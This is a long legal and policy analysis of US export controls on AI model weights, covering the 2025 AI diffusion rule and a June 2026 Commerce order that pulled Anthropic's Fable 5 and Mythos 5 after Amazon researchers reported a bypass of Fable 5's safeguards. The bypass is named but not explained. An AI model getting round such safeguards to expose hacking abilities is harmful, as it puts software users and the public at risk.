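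Companies based in the United States or in one of 18 close partners got much easier terms. A new license exception, Artificial Intelligence Authorization, let them hold controlled weights without a license anywhere except Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, as long as the site met certain security conditions by January 2026. The rule also lifted most deemed-export restrictions on these companies by exempting their permanent employees, so a Chinese engineer at a San Francisco laboratory could have kept working with the weights.

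The security conditions required an outside assessor to certify every year that the data center met a demanding federal standard for cloud services. The server area could not have windows, and either patrols or an intrusion-detection system had to cover the site around the clock. Operators had to refuse unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of an embargoed country.

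Other conditions dealt with theft over a network. The weights had to be kept on machines that held no other organization's data, and the operator had to limit how fast information could leave through each interface. If the permitted rate would let someone extract the weights within six months, the interface had to be a narrow API that the operator had reviewed and secured against extraction. For a one-terabyte file, that threshold is about 63 kilobytes a second. A busy chat service sends out far more text than that, so the API requirement would have applied to ordinary commercial use.

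### Three tiers for chips, two for weights

The rule sorted countries into three groups, which commentators called tiers. The top tier consisted of the United States and the 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. The bottom tier consisted of Macau and the embargoed countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. All other countries were in the middle tier.

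| Tier | Advanced chips | Controlled weights held by a local company | Controlled weights held there by a US or partner company | Remote use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 close partners | Few limits | No license if the site is secure | No license if the site is secure | No new restriction |
| Most other countries | Capped through 2027, with more for approved data centers | License, with a presumption of denial | No license if the site is secure | No new restriction |
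| Macau and embargoed countries | License, with a presumption of denial | License, with a presumption of denial | License required | No new restriction |

For chips, the middle tier was a compromise. Each country in it could import a fixed amount of computing power through 2027, and up to twice as much if its government gave the US government satisfactory assurances. Companies there could apply for approval to build larger data centers, and small orders needed no license.

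The rule made no such compromise for weights. An application from a Polish or Israeli company faced the same presumption of denial as one from a Chinese company. An American cloud provider could run the model from a secure data center in Warsaw without a license, though not from one in Beijing. But the Polish company could not have its own copy, and it could not get one through an office in Berlin either, because the rule depended on where a company's ultimate parent was headquartered.

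### Complaints about chips and complaints about weights

The list of partners split the European Union, with ten members in the top tier and seventeen outside it. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an early assessment, expected Poland and the Baltic states to feel the slight "bitterly", since they had strongly supported American security policy after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The top tier also left out Greece and Portugal, both longstanding NATO members. CSIS inferred that friendship was not enough and that Washington wanted partners whose export controls and enforcement resembled its own. It thought India's tradition of nonalignment and Switzerland's neutrality had probably counted against them, and noted that the rule put both countries, along with Israel, in the same group as Yemen.

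Most of the grievances CSIS described were about chips. It calculated that the national cap equaled 49,901 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or about 13,000 of a newer, more powerful model. CSIS expected Malaysia to lose the most, because it was on course to have the world's third-largest data center capacity by 2026. Oracle, an American cloud company, planned to invest $6.5 billion there, which would probably have broken a rule against a company placing more than 7 percent of its AI computing power in any one middle-tier country. But parts of the Middle East and Central Asia stood to gain, because they had previously needed a license for any advanced chip and could now buy some without one.

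The caps also drew opposition in the United States. John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution told Reason that they subjected roughly 150 countries to "byzantine" limits and would reduce demand for American chips. In April 2025 seven Republican senators asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to withdraw the whole rule. They argued that it would push countries toward "unregulated, cheap" Chinese substitutes or toward building their own technology, according to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*.

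Foreign customers had less reason to object to the control on weights, because they could still use the models over the internet and leading developers already kept their best weights private. The control mattered more to companies that wanted to run a leading model on their own machines and to governments that did not want to depend on a connection Washington might later cut.

Critics of the weights control focused on the exemption for published models. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, called the control "largely symbolic" because models such as Llama and DeepSeek were automatically exempt. CSIS saw a worse problem in the exemption, which gave laboratories in excluded countries a reason to release their models to everyone, including China. If such a laboratory trained a powerful model on American chips, the United States would control the weights unless the laboratory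 published them. CSIS warned that the rule could help create a rival set of technologies led by China, the most prolific contributor to open-source AI.

A laboratory would have faced that choice only if it could get enough computing power. BIS meant the chip caps to keep middle-tier countries behind the frontier, but the caps were looser than that aim suggests. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, and a training run might achieve 40 percent of that. A country that put its whole allowance of 49,901 chips in one data center could therefore have reached 10²⁶ operations in about two months, unless BIS forbade it as a condition of the chip licenses. Few countries would have concentrated their chips like this, but India or the United Arab Emirates conceivably might have.

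There is still a good case for the rule. Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in third countries to buy controlled chips, and BIS thought the risk was even greater with weights. A worldwide license requirement would have let BIS insist on secure storage before the most capable weights left the country, and given officials time to study each generation of models before it spread. The rule would have burdened ordinary users fairly little because it did not restrict their access. Its exemption for open weights was harder to defend on security grounds, since making a dangerous model free to download does not make it safer. BIS justified the exemption by saying that the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones, and it promised to monitor whether that changed.

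### Dropped in May 2025 but still in the regulations

In May 2025, shortly before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. Jenner & Block quote the agency as calling it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promising a much simpler replacement. BIS also told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule and said that a Federal Register notice would formalize the rescission, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The agency said it objected to the rule's complexity and its burden on American innovation, but it did not reject the idea of controlling weights.

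The rule had not been legally rescinded by early August 2026, although many accounts describe it as rescinded, which is a reasonable summary of the policy. In July 2026 the Federal Register's online record of the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) rule still linked it to a planned action entitled "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion". On August 7, 2026, *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, still contained the exception for partner-country companies and its references to ECCN 4E091.

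As of that date, the rule was unenforced but had not been repealed. A developer that sent controlled weights to a Polish company would therefore have been relying on a policy of non-enforcement, which officials can change much more easily than a regulation.

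## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Thirteen months after it stopped enforcing the rule on weights, the Trump administration imposed its own control on AI models in a letter to one company, Anthropic. Anthropic responded by shutting off its two newest models for all users, including Americans. Commerce narrowed the order in a second letter two weeks later and withdrew it in a third. The administration and Anthropic gave conflicting accounts of the danger that prompted the order.

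### Three days on the market

In April 2026 Anthropic shared a model called Mythos with a small group of companies and institutions so they could repair their own systems, in a program called Project Glasswing. It withheld the model from everyone else because Mythos was so good at finding weaknesses in software. On June 9 the company released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public, with safeguards that pass certain questions about cybersecurity and biology to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only Glasswing partners could use it.

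Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, tested Fable 5 that week, found a way around its safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then described the problem to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on Thursday, June 11. Jassy also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. It isn't clear who initiated this. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

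By Friday the administration wanted both models withdrawn. An official told Axios that the government had started early that day and spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic. A source at the company said instead that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access.

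### The letter of June 12

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick addressed the letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The company would need an individual license to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located", according to the copy quoted in Bloomberg's report, which Business Standard carried. The requirement applied "until further notice", and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for ignoring it.

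Lutnick identified the models by name. He set no computing threshold and described no dangerous capability, so another developer could not tell from the letter whether its model might be next. He also did not specify what counted as exporting a "model". Anthropic took the order to cover any use of the models by a foreigner, although lawyers dispute whether remote use is an export.

The letter contained no exceptions, so a British intelligence agency needed a license on the same terms as a Russian one, and Anthropic needed one for its own foreign engineers. The January 2025 rule had been far less strict with allies and foreign staff. Chris McGuire, who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, said in *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026) that his colleagues had generally exempted new technology controls from the deemed-export rule because they worried about the effect on American business.

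Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first, a section of ECRA, lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert quoted in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report published by Dawn, said the department had never used that power before. The second, the provision on military-intelligence users described earlier, applies to a short list of countries. Lutnick wrote that such users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models.

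Harvard Law Review points out that he did not explain which military-intelligence uses he had in mind. A fear about a handful of countries also does not obviously justify requiring a license for Canada. The best argument for the wider ban is that people can disguise their location online, so Russian officers could have reached the models through an account in Toronto. But the same argument would justify a worldwide ban on almost any online service a hostile government might want to use.

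### Why Americans lost access too

The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says this left no time to build a way of checking users' nationality. Compliance was especially hard for business accounts. An American hospital, for example, would have had to keep its Indian and British doctors off the models, and Anthropic would have needed some assurance that it had done so. Because each mistake carried a penalty, the company chose to disable both models for everyone. Its other models stayed online.

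Lutnick seems to have intended the order to take the model off the market. When Amodei told him on Friday evening that the order meant Anthropic could not offer the model, he replied, "That's the point", according to a Wall Street Journal account quoted in *The Once And Future Fable #3* by the blogger thezvi. Export law does not give Commerce a general power to take a product off the American market, but the order had that effect because Anthropic could not administer its ban on foreign users.

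A narrower shutdown might have been possible for Mythos 5, because its users were known organizations. About 200 firms, including Apple, Cisco and Microsoft, had access to Mythos through Glasswing. Anthropic could have asked the American ones to keep foreign employees from using the model, but that would have taken time, and the letter allowed none. Reddie suggests that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose for Anthropic. Losing the model gave American customers a reason to complain to Washington, though there is no evidence that the company planned this.

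### Mythos 5 returns first

Senior Anthropic engineers flew to Washington that weekend and met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday, June 15. The talks soon stalled. Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown later met Lutnick in person, while Amodei kept a low profile to reduce friction, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

On June 26 Lutnick sent Brown a second letter. It lifted the license requirement for Mythos 5 for the organizations listed in its Annex A and for their foreign employees. Anthropic's own foreign employees could also use the model again. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that Annex A listed more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios'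 *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*.

A German analyst at a listed American bank could therefore use Mythos 5, but an analyst at a bank in Frankfurt could not. Mythos 5 had become available again before Fable 5, though it was the stronger model and had fewer safeguards. This order makes some sense if the government cared mainly about knowing who the users were. It made less sense inside Anthropic, where foreign employees could now use Mythos 5 without a license but, under the letter's terms, still needed one for Fable 5.

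On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day. It was still negotiating with the government over when the remaining Glasswing partners, including foreign ones, would get Mythos 5 back, even though their access no longer required a license.

| | June 12 letter | June 26 letter | June 30 letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | License for every destination and every foreign person | No change | No license |
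| Mythos 5 | License for every destination and every foreign person | No license for Annex A organizations, their foreign employees or Anthropic's; license for everyone else | No license |
| What Commerce could do next | Keep the requirement "until further notice" | Change the list or the license requirements | Reimpose a license requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments |

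In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) describes these terms from the third letter. Anthropic published a fuller list of commitments. For models that substantially advance capabilities relevant to national security, it promised government testers early access to the model and its safeguards. It also offered staff and computing power for joint research, and said it would work toward a voluntary security standard for the industry.

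The company had also trained a new filter that blocks more than 99 percent of attempts to use the technique Amazon reported, but it blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

None of the published commitments concerns foreigners. Anthropic did not agree to check nationality or to keep Fable 5 out of any additional country. This suggests that the ban on foreign users was mainly a way to get the model withdrawn and changed.

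### How serious was the flaw?

Both sides agree that the government asked Anthropic to act before sending the first letter, and that the models stayed online. The next day, David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, gave the administration's account on X. He wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, that Amodei had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the administration had then acted "reluctantly". According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks argued that a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon was serious almost by definition, and that Anthropic itself had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as one. Another official blamed the company's "recklessness", according to Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on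 latest AI models* (2026).

Semafor's sources also said officials suspected that a China-linked group had already gained access. Anthropic replied that the White House had never mentioned Chinese access when they discussed the bypass, and that Anthropic blocks its products in China. According to thezvi, The Verge later traced the suspicion to a brief incident some weeks earlier.

Anthropic published its own account on the night of the order, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It wrote that the government had given only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that the demonstration Anthropic had reviewed turned up a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. It added that testers from the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organizations had spent thousands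 of hours on the safeguards before the release without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic doubted that any developer could prevent every narrow jailbreak, and warned that applying the government's standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases.

Anthropic acknowledged in a later post that in one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. But it said that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If that is right, keeping Fable 5 from Chinese military intelligence would not have denied it any capability shown in Amazon's report.

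The outside evidence mostly favors Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who heads the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's own testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

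The harder issue is what else the same method might have unlocked. Anthropic describes the underlying model as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. The safeguards keep those abilities from the public, and an official who learned that they had failed once could reasonably worry that they would fail again, even if the first result was trivial. thezvi, who considered the order absurd, proposed testing whether someone using the reported method on Fable 5 could exploit an unrepaired flaw in real software that otherwise only Mythos could exploit. Anthropic says the method exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos, and the administration published no test showing otherwise.

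Even thezvi, a sympathetic observer, faulted Anthropic's handling of Friday afternoon and thought the company should have taken Fable 5 down when asked, then argued about the evidence afterward. Anthropic's defenders can answer that it had told the government about the June 9 release several times and heard no objection. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release.

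### Suspicions of a grudge

The administration and Anthropic had been fighting for months. The company wanted its Pentagon contract to forbid the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. In March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government had never before given an American business, and the company sued. Sacks had earlier accused Anthropic of scaring people about AI to win regulations that would favor it. After the June order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated online, writing that each passing day vindicated the Pentagon's decision to expel the company. Rozenshtein noted at the time that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities.

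Sacks denied any connection with the earlier disputes, and some of the evidence supports him. The warning came from Amazon, one of the investors with the most to lose if Anthropic suffered. The National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to Washington Post reporting summarized by Herrera and Nolan. Officials had approved a list of 111 organizations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic then told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. SK Telecom, the firm named in some reports, said there was no basis for linking it to China.

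The administration also put pressure on OpenAI, a company it liked. On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. OpenAI received no public order and had not yet released the model widely, so it lost much less than Anthropic did. Still, the request is hard to explain as part of a vendetta against Anthropic. Officials seem to have meant what one of them had told Axios, that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the government first.

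Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser on AI, said he could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. McGuire saw both deep animosity and a real security problem, and thought OpenAI or Google might never have received such an order. McGuire's view seems about right. The hostility better explains why a dispute about one flaw became a worldwide shutdown within a day than why officials were worried.

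### No interagency review

On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress sent Lutnick twelve questions. Rep. Liccardo's office published them in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026). The members asked what evidence he had of a military-intelligence risk, whether Commerce had tested other companies' models against the same standard, and what would persuade him to lift the order. They also asked whether he had followed the interagency and public-notice process that ECRA requires before the government identifies an emerging technology for control.

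Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary who runs BIS, answered part of this at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing in July. He testified that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licenses, but an is-informed letter does not need their formal approval. His answer fits the provision on military-intelligence users better than the ECRA section that Lutnick also cited, because the members' question about process concerned the ECRA section.

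Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, asked about Jassy's reported warning. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny it. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and that the government had evaluated the risks of the model's spread. When Jayapal asked whether BIS had done the analysis itself, he said such assessments were CAISI's job. He did not say when CAISI had made one, and the only CAISI judgment Anthropic has reported is the favorable one about its safeguards.

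Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration increasingly made major policy through private letters to single companies. Another Democrat, Ami Bera, asked how the government could compel the next developer to submit a model for testing when the framework in President Trump's June 2 executive order was voluntary. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the framework.

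## The legal dispute over whether remote use of a model is an export

Commerce has not published a legal argument for the June order, so lawyers have had to reconstruct one from Lutnick's letter. The argument depends on three premises: Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are items subject to the EAR; letting a foreign person use them over the internet is an export, or a release that counts as one; and the provisions Lutnick cited allow a worldwide license requirement. Rozenshtein, writing the day before the letter became public, thought the legal framework "at least facially plausible". Harvard Law Review, which had the letter's text, called the legal backing "novel and uncertain". Most of the dispute is about the second premise, which is also the weakest.

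### Is a model an item?

The government has a good case that the EAR cover at least a model's files, meaning its weights and code. The regulations cover every item of US origin, including software and technology, so it is hard to argue that these files fall outside them. BIS also did not need to add the files to its control list, because the military-intelligence provision that Lutnick cited applies to any item subject to the EAR.

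Lutnick imposed the requirement on each "Model" by name, not on its weights or code. Mayer Brown's lawyers write on Mondaq that Commerce had never treated a model itself as controlled technology. ECRA defines technology as information "necessary" (the EAR say "required") to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick did not name that item. The EAR's definition of technology does include the word "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996, long before anyone sold access to a language model.

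The loose wording matters for the next premise because it leaves unclear whether the controlled item is the weights or the running service. Customers never receive the weights. They do receive the service, but a service is not a commodity, software or technology.

### What BIS told cloud companies

In 2008 a company asked BIS whether renting out computing power over the internet was an export. BIS replied in January 2009 that it was not, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The provider therefore had no duty to ask about a customer's nationality. Sending controlled software or unpublished manuals to the customer would still be an export.

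In a second opinion, in January 2011, BIS required no deemed-export license for a cloud provider's foreign IT administrators, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013). The Export Compliance Training Institute's *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud* notes that, under the same opinion, staff who get access to controlled software or technology can still need one. On that reasoning, a German researcher at Anthropic who works directly with the weights might need a license, while a German colleague who only types questions into the model would not.

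The third opinion addresses the service most similar to a chatbot. The company that requested it ran an online store where customers used software on the provider's servers instead of downloading it. Some of the software was restricted encryption software, and some of the users might be foreign governments. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) concluded that there was no export of software, and therefore no basis for a license requirement. The argument against requiring a license seems stronger for Fable 5, which was not on any control list in force.

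All three opinions are still on BIS's public list of *Advisory Opinions*, and the cloud industry has relied on them for years. The government can reply that each opinion addressed one company's specific facts, and BIS warned in 2009 that different facts might lead to different obligations. The provider in the 2009 case rented out computers without seeing what its customers ran on them, while Anthropic supplies the capability itself. This distinguishes Anthropic from the 2009 provider, but hardly from the 2014 one, which supplied the software with all its features.

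BIS may also change its public position, but it would normally be expected to explain why. A confidential letter to one company is an odd way to reverse a position that a whole industry relies on.

### Release, object code and distillation

When a foreign national in New York uses a model on a server in Virginia, nothing leaves the country. To treat that use as an export, the government has to show that the developer "released" technology or source code to that person, known as a deemed export.

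A 2016 BIS rule sets a fairly high bar for what counts as a release of technology. According to Harvard Law Review, BIS explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that "potential access" to technology is not one because it does not reveal the technology. Someone using Fable 5 types a prompt and gets text back without seeing the weights, the architecture or the source code.

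The government's best reply is that remote access allows distillation. If a foreign laboratory can train its own model on enough of Fable 5's answers, it can get some of what the weights contain, only more slowly. Anthropic can't easily dismiss this argument, because it has warned that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories have extracted its models' capabilities in this way.

That reply is difficult to reconcile with how the EAR treat object code. They exclude it from deemed exports even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct something like the source code from it. Harvard Law Review argues that if the possibility of laborious extraction does not turn object code into a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should do so for a model. Anthropic's case is stronger still, because a person with a Fable 5 account holds no copy of the model, while a person with object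 code holds a complete working copy of the program.

The exclusion applies only to releases inside the United States. For users abroad, the developer has to rely on the cloud opinions and argue that it sent those users no software.

Distillation takes a very large number of questions, so it might justify a license for bulk use or a duty to monitor for accounts that seem to be collecting training data. It is a poor reason to treat a single question from an ordinary user abroad as an export of the model.

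### Two answers for an engineer in São Paulo

BIS added in its 2014 opinion that, although the store exported no software, "there may be export of technology in this context". That leaves room for Rozenshtein's theory that a model's answers can themselves be controlled technology, and his theory avoids the difficulty about release.

Suppose an engineer in São Paulo has a 40-qubit quantum computer whose error rate is slightly too high for US controls to cover it. She uploads her test data to a model, which works out an unpublished calibration procedure that brings the error rate into the controlled range. If BIS controls the know-how along with the machine, as it often does, the model's answer is information required to develop a controlled item. Sending it to Brazil could require a license, but sending it to Canada might not, because Canada has adopted an equivalent control on quantum computers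 and qualifies for an exception.

The same engineer then asks the model to translate her laboratory's lease into English. The translation involves no controlled item, so under the theory the government has no authority over it. The June order blocked both answers in both Brazil and Canada.

Many technical answers would fall between these two. If she asked for a summary of published research on reducing errors, each fact in it would be public and outside the EAR, though the summary itself would be new. Officials would have to decide whether combining public facts had produced something controlled.

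It is also unclear who the exporter would be. In 2009 BIS said that a cloud provider is not the exporter of data that a customer produces on the provider's computers and then sends abroad, because the customer gets the main benefit. Anthropic could make the same argument about answers its customers request. The government would respond that the cloud customer supplied its own program and data, whereas the engineer's calibration procedure came from the model.

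The theory is reasonable for single answers, but it cannot support the June order by itself. A developer cannot apply for a license for an answer the model has not yet written, so in practice the government would have to require filters or ban access. Rozenshtein says a ban would have to be justified as prevention, on the grounds that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to stop the dangerous answers. Harvard Law Review objects that this reasoning again treats potential access as a release. Lutnick's letter also did not mention individual answers.

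### A military-intelligence rule and a user in Canada

Even if remote access to a model is an export, Lutnick needed legal authority to restrict it in every country. The military-intelligence provision, 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), depends on a risk of diversion to a short list of countries that does not include Canada.

The provision can apply to a Canadian customer only through the word "diversion". BIS may require a license for a sale to a friendly country if it expects the goods to end up somewhere else, and a Russian service could hide behind a Canadian account or get the model's answers from a Canadian company. Mondaq's article accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the finding of risk some factual basis. But the provision covers "specific" exports, reexports and transfers, and a requirement that applies to every foreign person and every use specifies only the product. The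 lawyers found no precedent for such a requirement.

The other power, the ECRA section on interim controls (50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1)), suits a worldwide rule better because it covers a technology rather than a group of dangerous users. Its weakness is a dispute over whether Commerce first had to go through the interagency and public process that members of Congress asked about in June. It also doesn't settle the second premise, because the power to control a technology doesn't establish whether a person who sends a prompt has received any of it.

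In the 2009 opinion, BIS noted that a separate, narrower rule, section 744.6, restricts what Americans may do for certain foreign weapons programs, even through services that are not exports. A cloud provider needs a license if it knows it is directly assisting a missile program in a listed country. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that it is doing so, so a provider can't escape the requirement just by not asking. But BIS said the provider need not check users' nationality, because the missile rule concerns activities in or by those countries, not their citizens living elsewhere. The June order, by contrast, applied by nationality, covered every country and did not depend on what Anthropic knew.

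### Published items, free speech and sanctions

Harvard Law Review calls the EAR's exclusion for published software "a plausible out" for Anthropic, because the public could use Fable 5. This objection to the order is probably the weakest, since the exclusion depends on the public being able to download the software or pass it on, and nobody could do either with Fable 5. Mythos 5 was not available to the public in any form. The exclusion would help more with the models' answers, since published information stays outside the EAR when a model repeats it.

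A constitutional challenge would start from the reasoning in *Bernstein*, where the appeals panel objected to a license scheme for source code that gave officials unlimited discretion. The June letter had the same defect, because Lutnick set no standard for granting a license and no deadline for deciding. But the panel protected source code because programmers use it to express ideas to each other, so a court would first have to decide whose expression a model's answer is. Anthropic could claim it as the model's developer, and American customers could claim a right to receive it. Neither claim is obviously wrong, but both go well beyond *Bernstein*.

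Sanctions law covers services more readily than export control law does. The Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs most US sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), and its Russia program already covers some cloud-based services. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* pointed out that an American company letting someone in Iran use its software online might export nothing in BIS's view and still break OFAC's rules by exporting a service. The US government therefore already had a legal way to block some foreign users from American models.

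The Berman Amendment, a clause of IEEPA, bars the President from using the act to control "informational materials", and Fable 5 and its answers arguably qualify, according to Harvard Law Review. The parallel exception in OFAC's regulations concerns material that already exists, which would fit a finished book better than an answer written on request. The amendment does not limit ECRA, the law Lutnick relied on, but an administration that switched to sanctions law to avoid the argument about exports would have to face it. That administration would also have to do without is-informed letters, for which OFAC has no direct equivalent.

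### Legion LegalTech v. United States

One customer, Legion LegalTech, challenged the order in a lawsuit filed in Washington on June 23, 2026 (No. 1:26-cv-02225). The American company makes software for litigators, and some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* reports that Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential" because it could never recover the ground it lost to competitors while Fable 5 was unavailable. Its chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, said the government could do the same to OpenAI next.

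Legion argued that it had a contractual right to use the model and that the order exceeded the government's authority under both ECRA and IEEPA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also raised the argument about informational materials. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the judge to vacate the order and signaled that it would seek an injunction.

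Legion was a good plaintiff for testing the military-intelligence theory, since Canadian programmers building tools for lawyers are far removed from Russian intelligence. But the government withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, and Legion then dropped its claims, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on July 7. The judge never ruled on whether remote use is an export. Anthropic could have raised the same arguments and had more at stake, but it negotiated instead and told reporters that it was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter.

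A similar order could end the same way. The developer loses money every day its model is offline and needs the government's goodwill for the next release, so it has strong reasons to settle. Once it does, its customers have nothing left to sue over. Commerce can therefore keep using a legally doubtful power for some time without defending it in court.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress was considering the gap before the Anthropic dispute. On January 12, 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend ECRA to let Commerce control remote access as well as exports, reexports and transfers. The vote was 369 to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

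The U.S. House text of the *Remote Access Security Act* defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location. The use counts only if the Secretary of Commerce determines that it could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Commerce would have to keep two congressional committees informed about planned regulations but would not need their approval.

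The bill's supporters talked mostly about Chinese companies renting American chips in foreign data centers. "You can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either," Representative Bill Huizenga said in the debate (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). But the items it covers can also be software or technology, so the bill would apply to models too. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a cosponsor, said it could cover tools for offensive cyber operations, for example.

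Baumgartner also told the House that the bill defined remote access as access by people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, including Hong Kong and Macau. The text the House passed has no such list and applies to any "foreign person". If the Secretary made the required finding about risk, Commerce could restrict access by a bank in Toronto or a German tourist in New York, but not by an American in Munich.

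The bill's existence weakens the legal case for the June order. Its sponsor, Michael Lawler, told the House that export controls as written "do not apply to remote access". Gabe Amo, the Democrat managing the debate, said more cautiously that current law did not "explicitly" cover it. Mayer Brown's lawyers read the bill as lawmakers' judgment that BIS would need more authority, whereas Lutnick assumed in his letter that he already had it. But a bill that only one chamber has passed can't change what an older statute means, and legislators sometimes write laws to confirm a power that already exists.

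BIS's own conduct is stronger evidence. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the agency lobbied for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed one. Congress also left BIS's view of cloud services unchanged when it enacted ECRA in 2018, although that view was already public. Harvard Law Review suggests that Congress accepted the deemed-export rule by leaving it alone. If so, the same reasoning would support the cloud opinions.

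On November 19, 2026, BIS published a rule that regulated remote access without the bill, though only for chips. The rule requires a license to send advanced chips to a foreign data center if the exporter knows that the center will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in Macau or an embargoed country such as China. The threshold is roughly the computing power of 760 Nvidia H100 chips. If a data center already has the chips and later starts serving such a customer, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs permission. The rule also formally rescinded the January 2025 AI diffusion rule, which had created the control list's entry for model weights.

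WilmerHale doubts that BIS has statutory authority for all of this. The chip rule still has a stronger legal basis than the Anthropic order, because a physical item left the United States and BIS is regulating what happens to it afterward. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that the rule narrows BIS's old position on cloud services without wholly reversing it. BIS could perhaps do the same for weights that a developer installs in Ireland, by making the export license depend on who may use the Irish server. If the model stays in Virginia, BIS has no earlier export to attach such a condition to.

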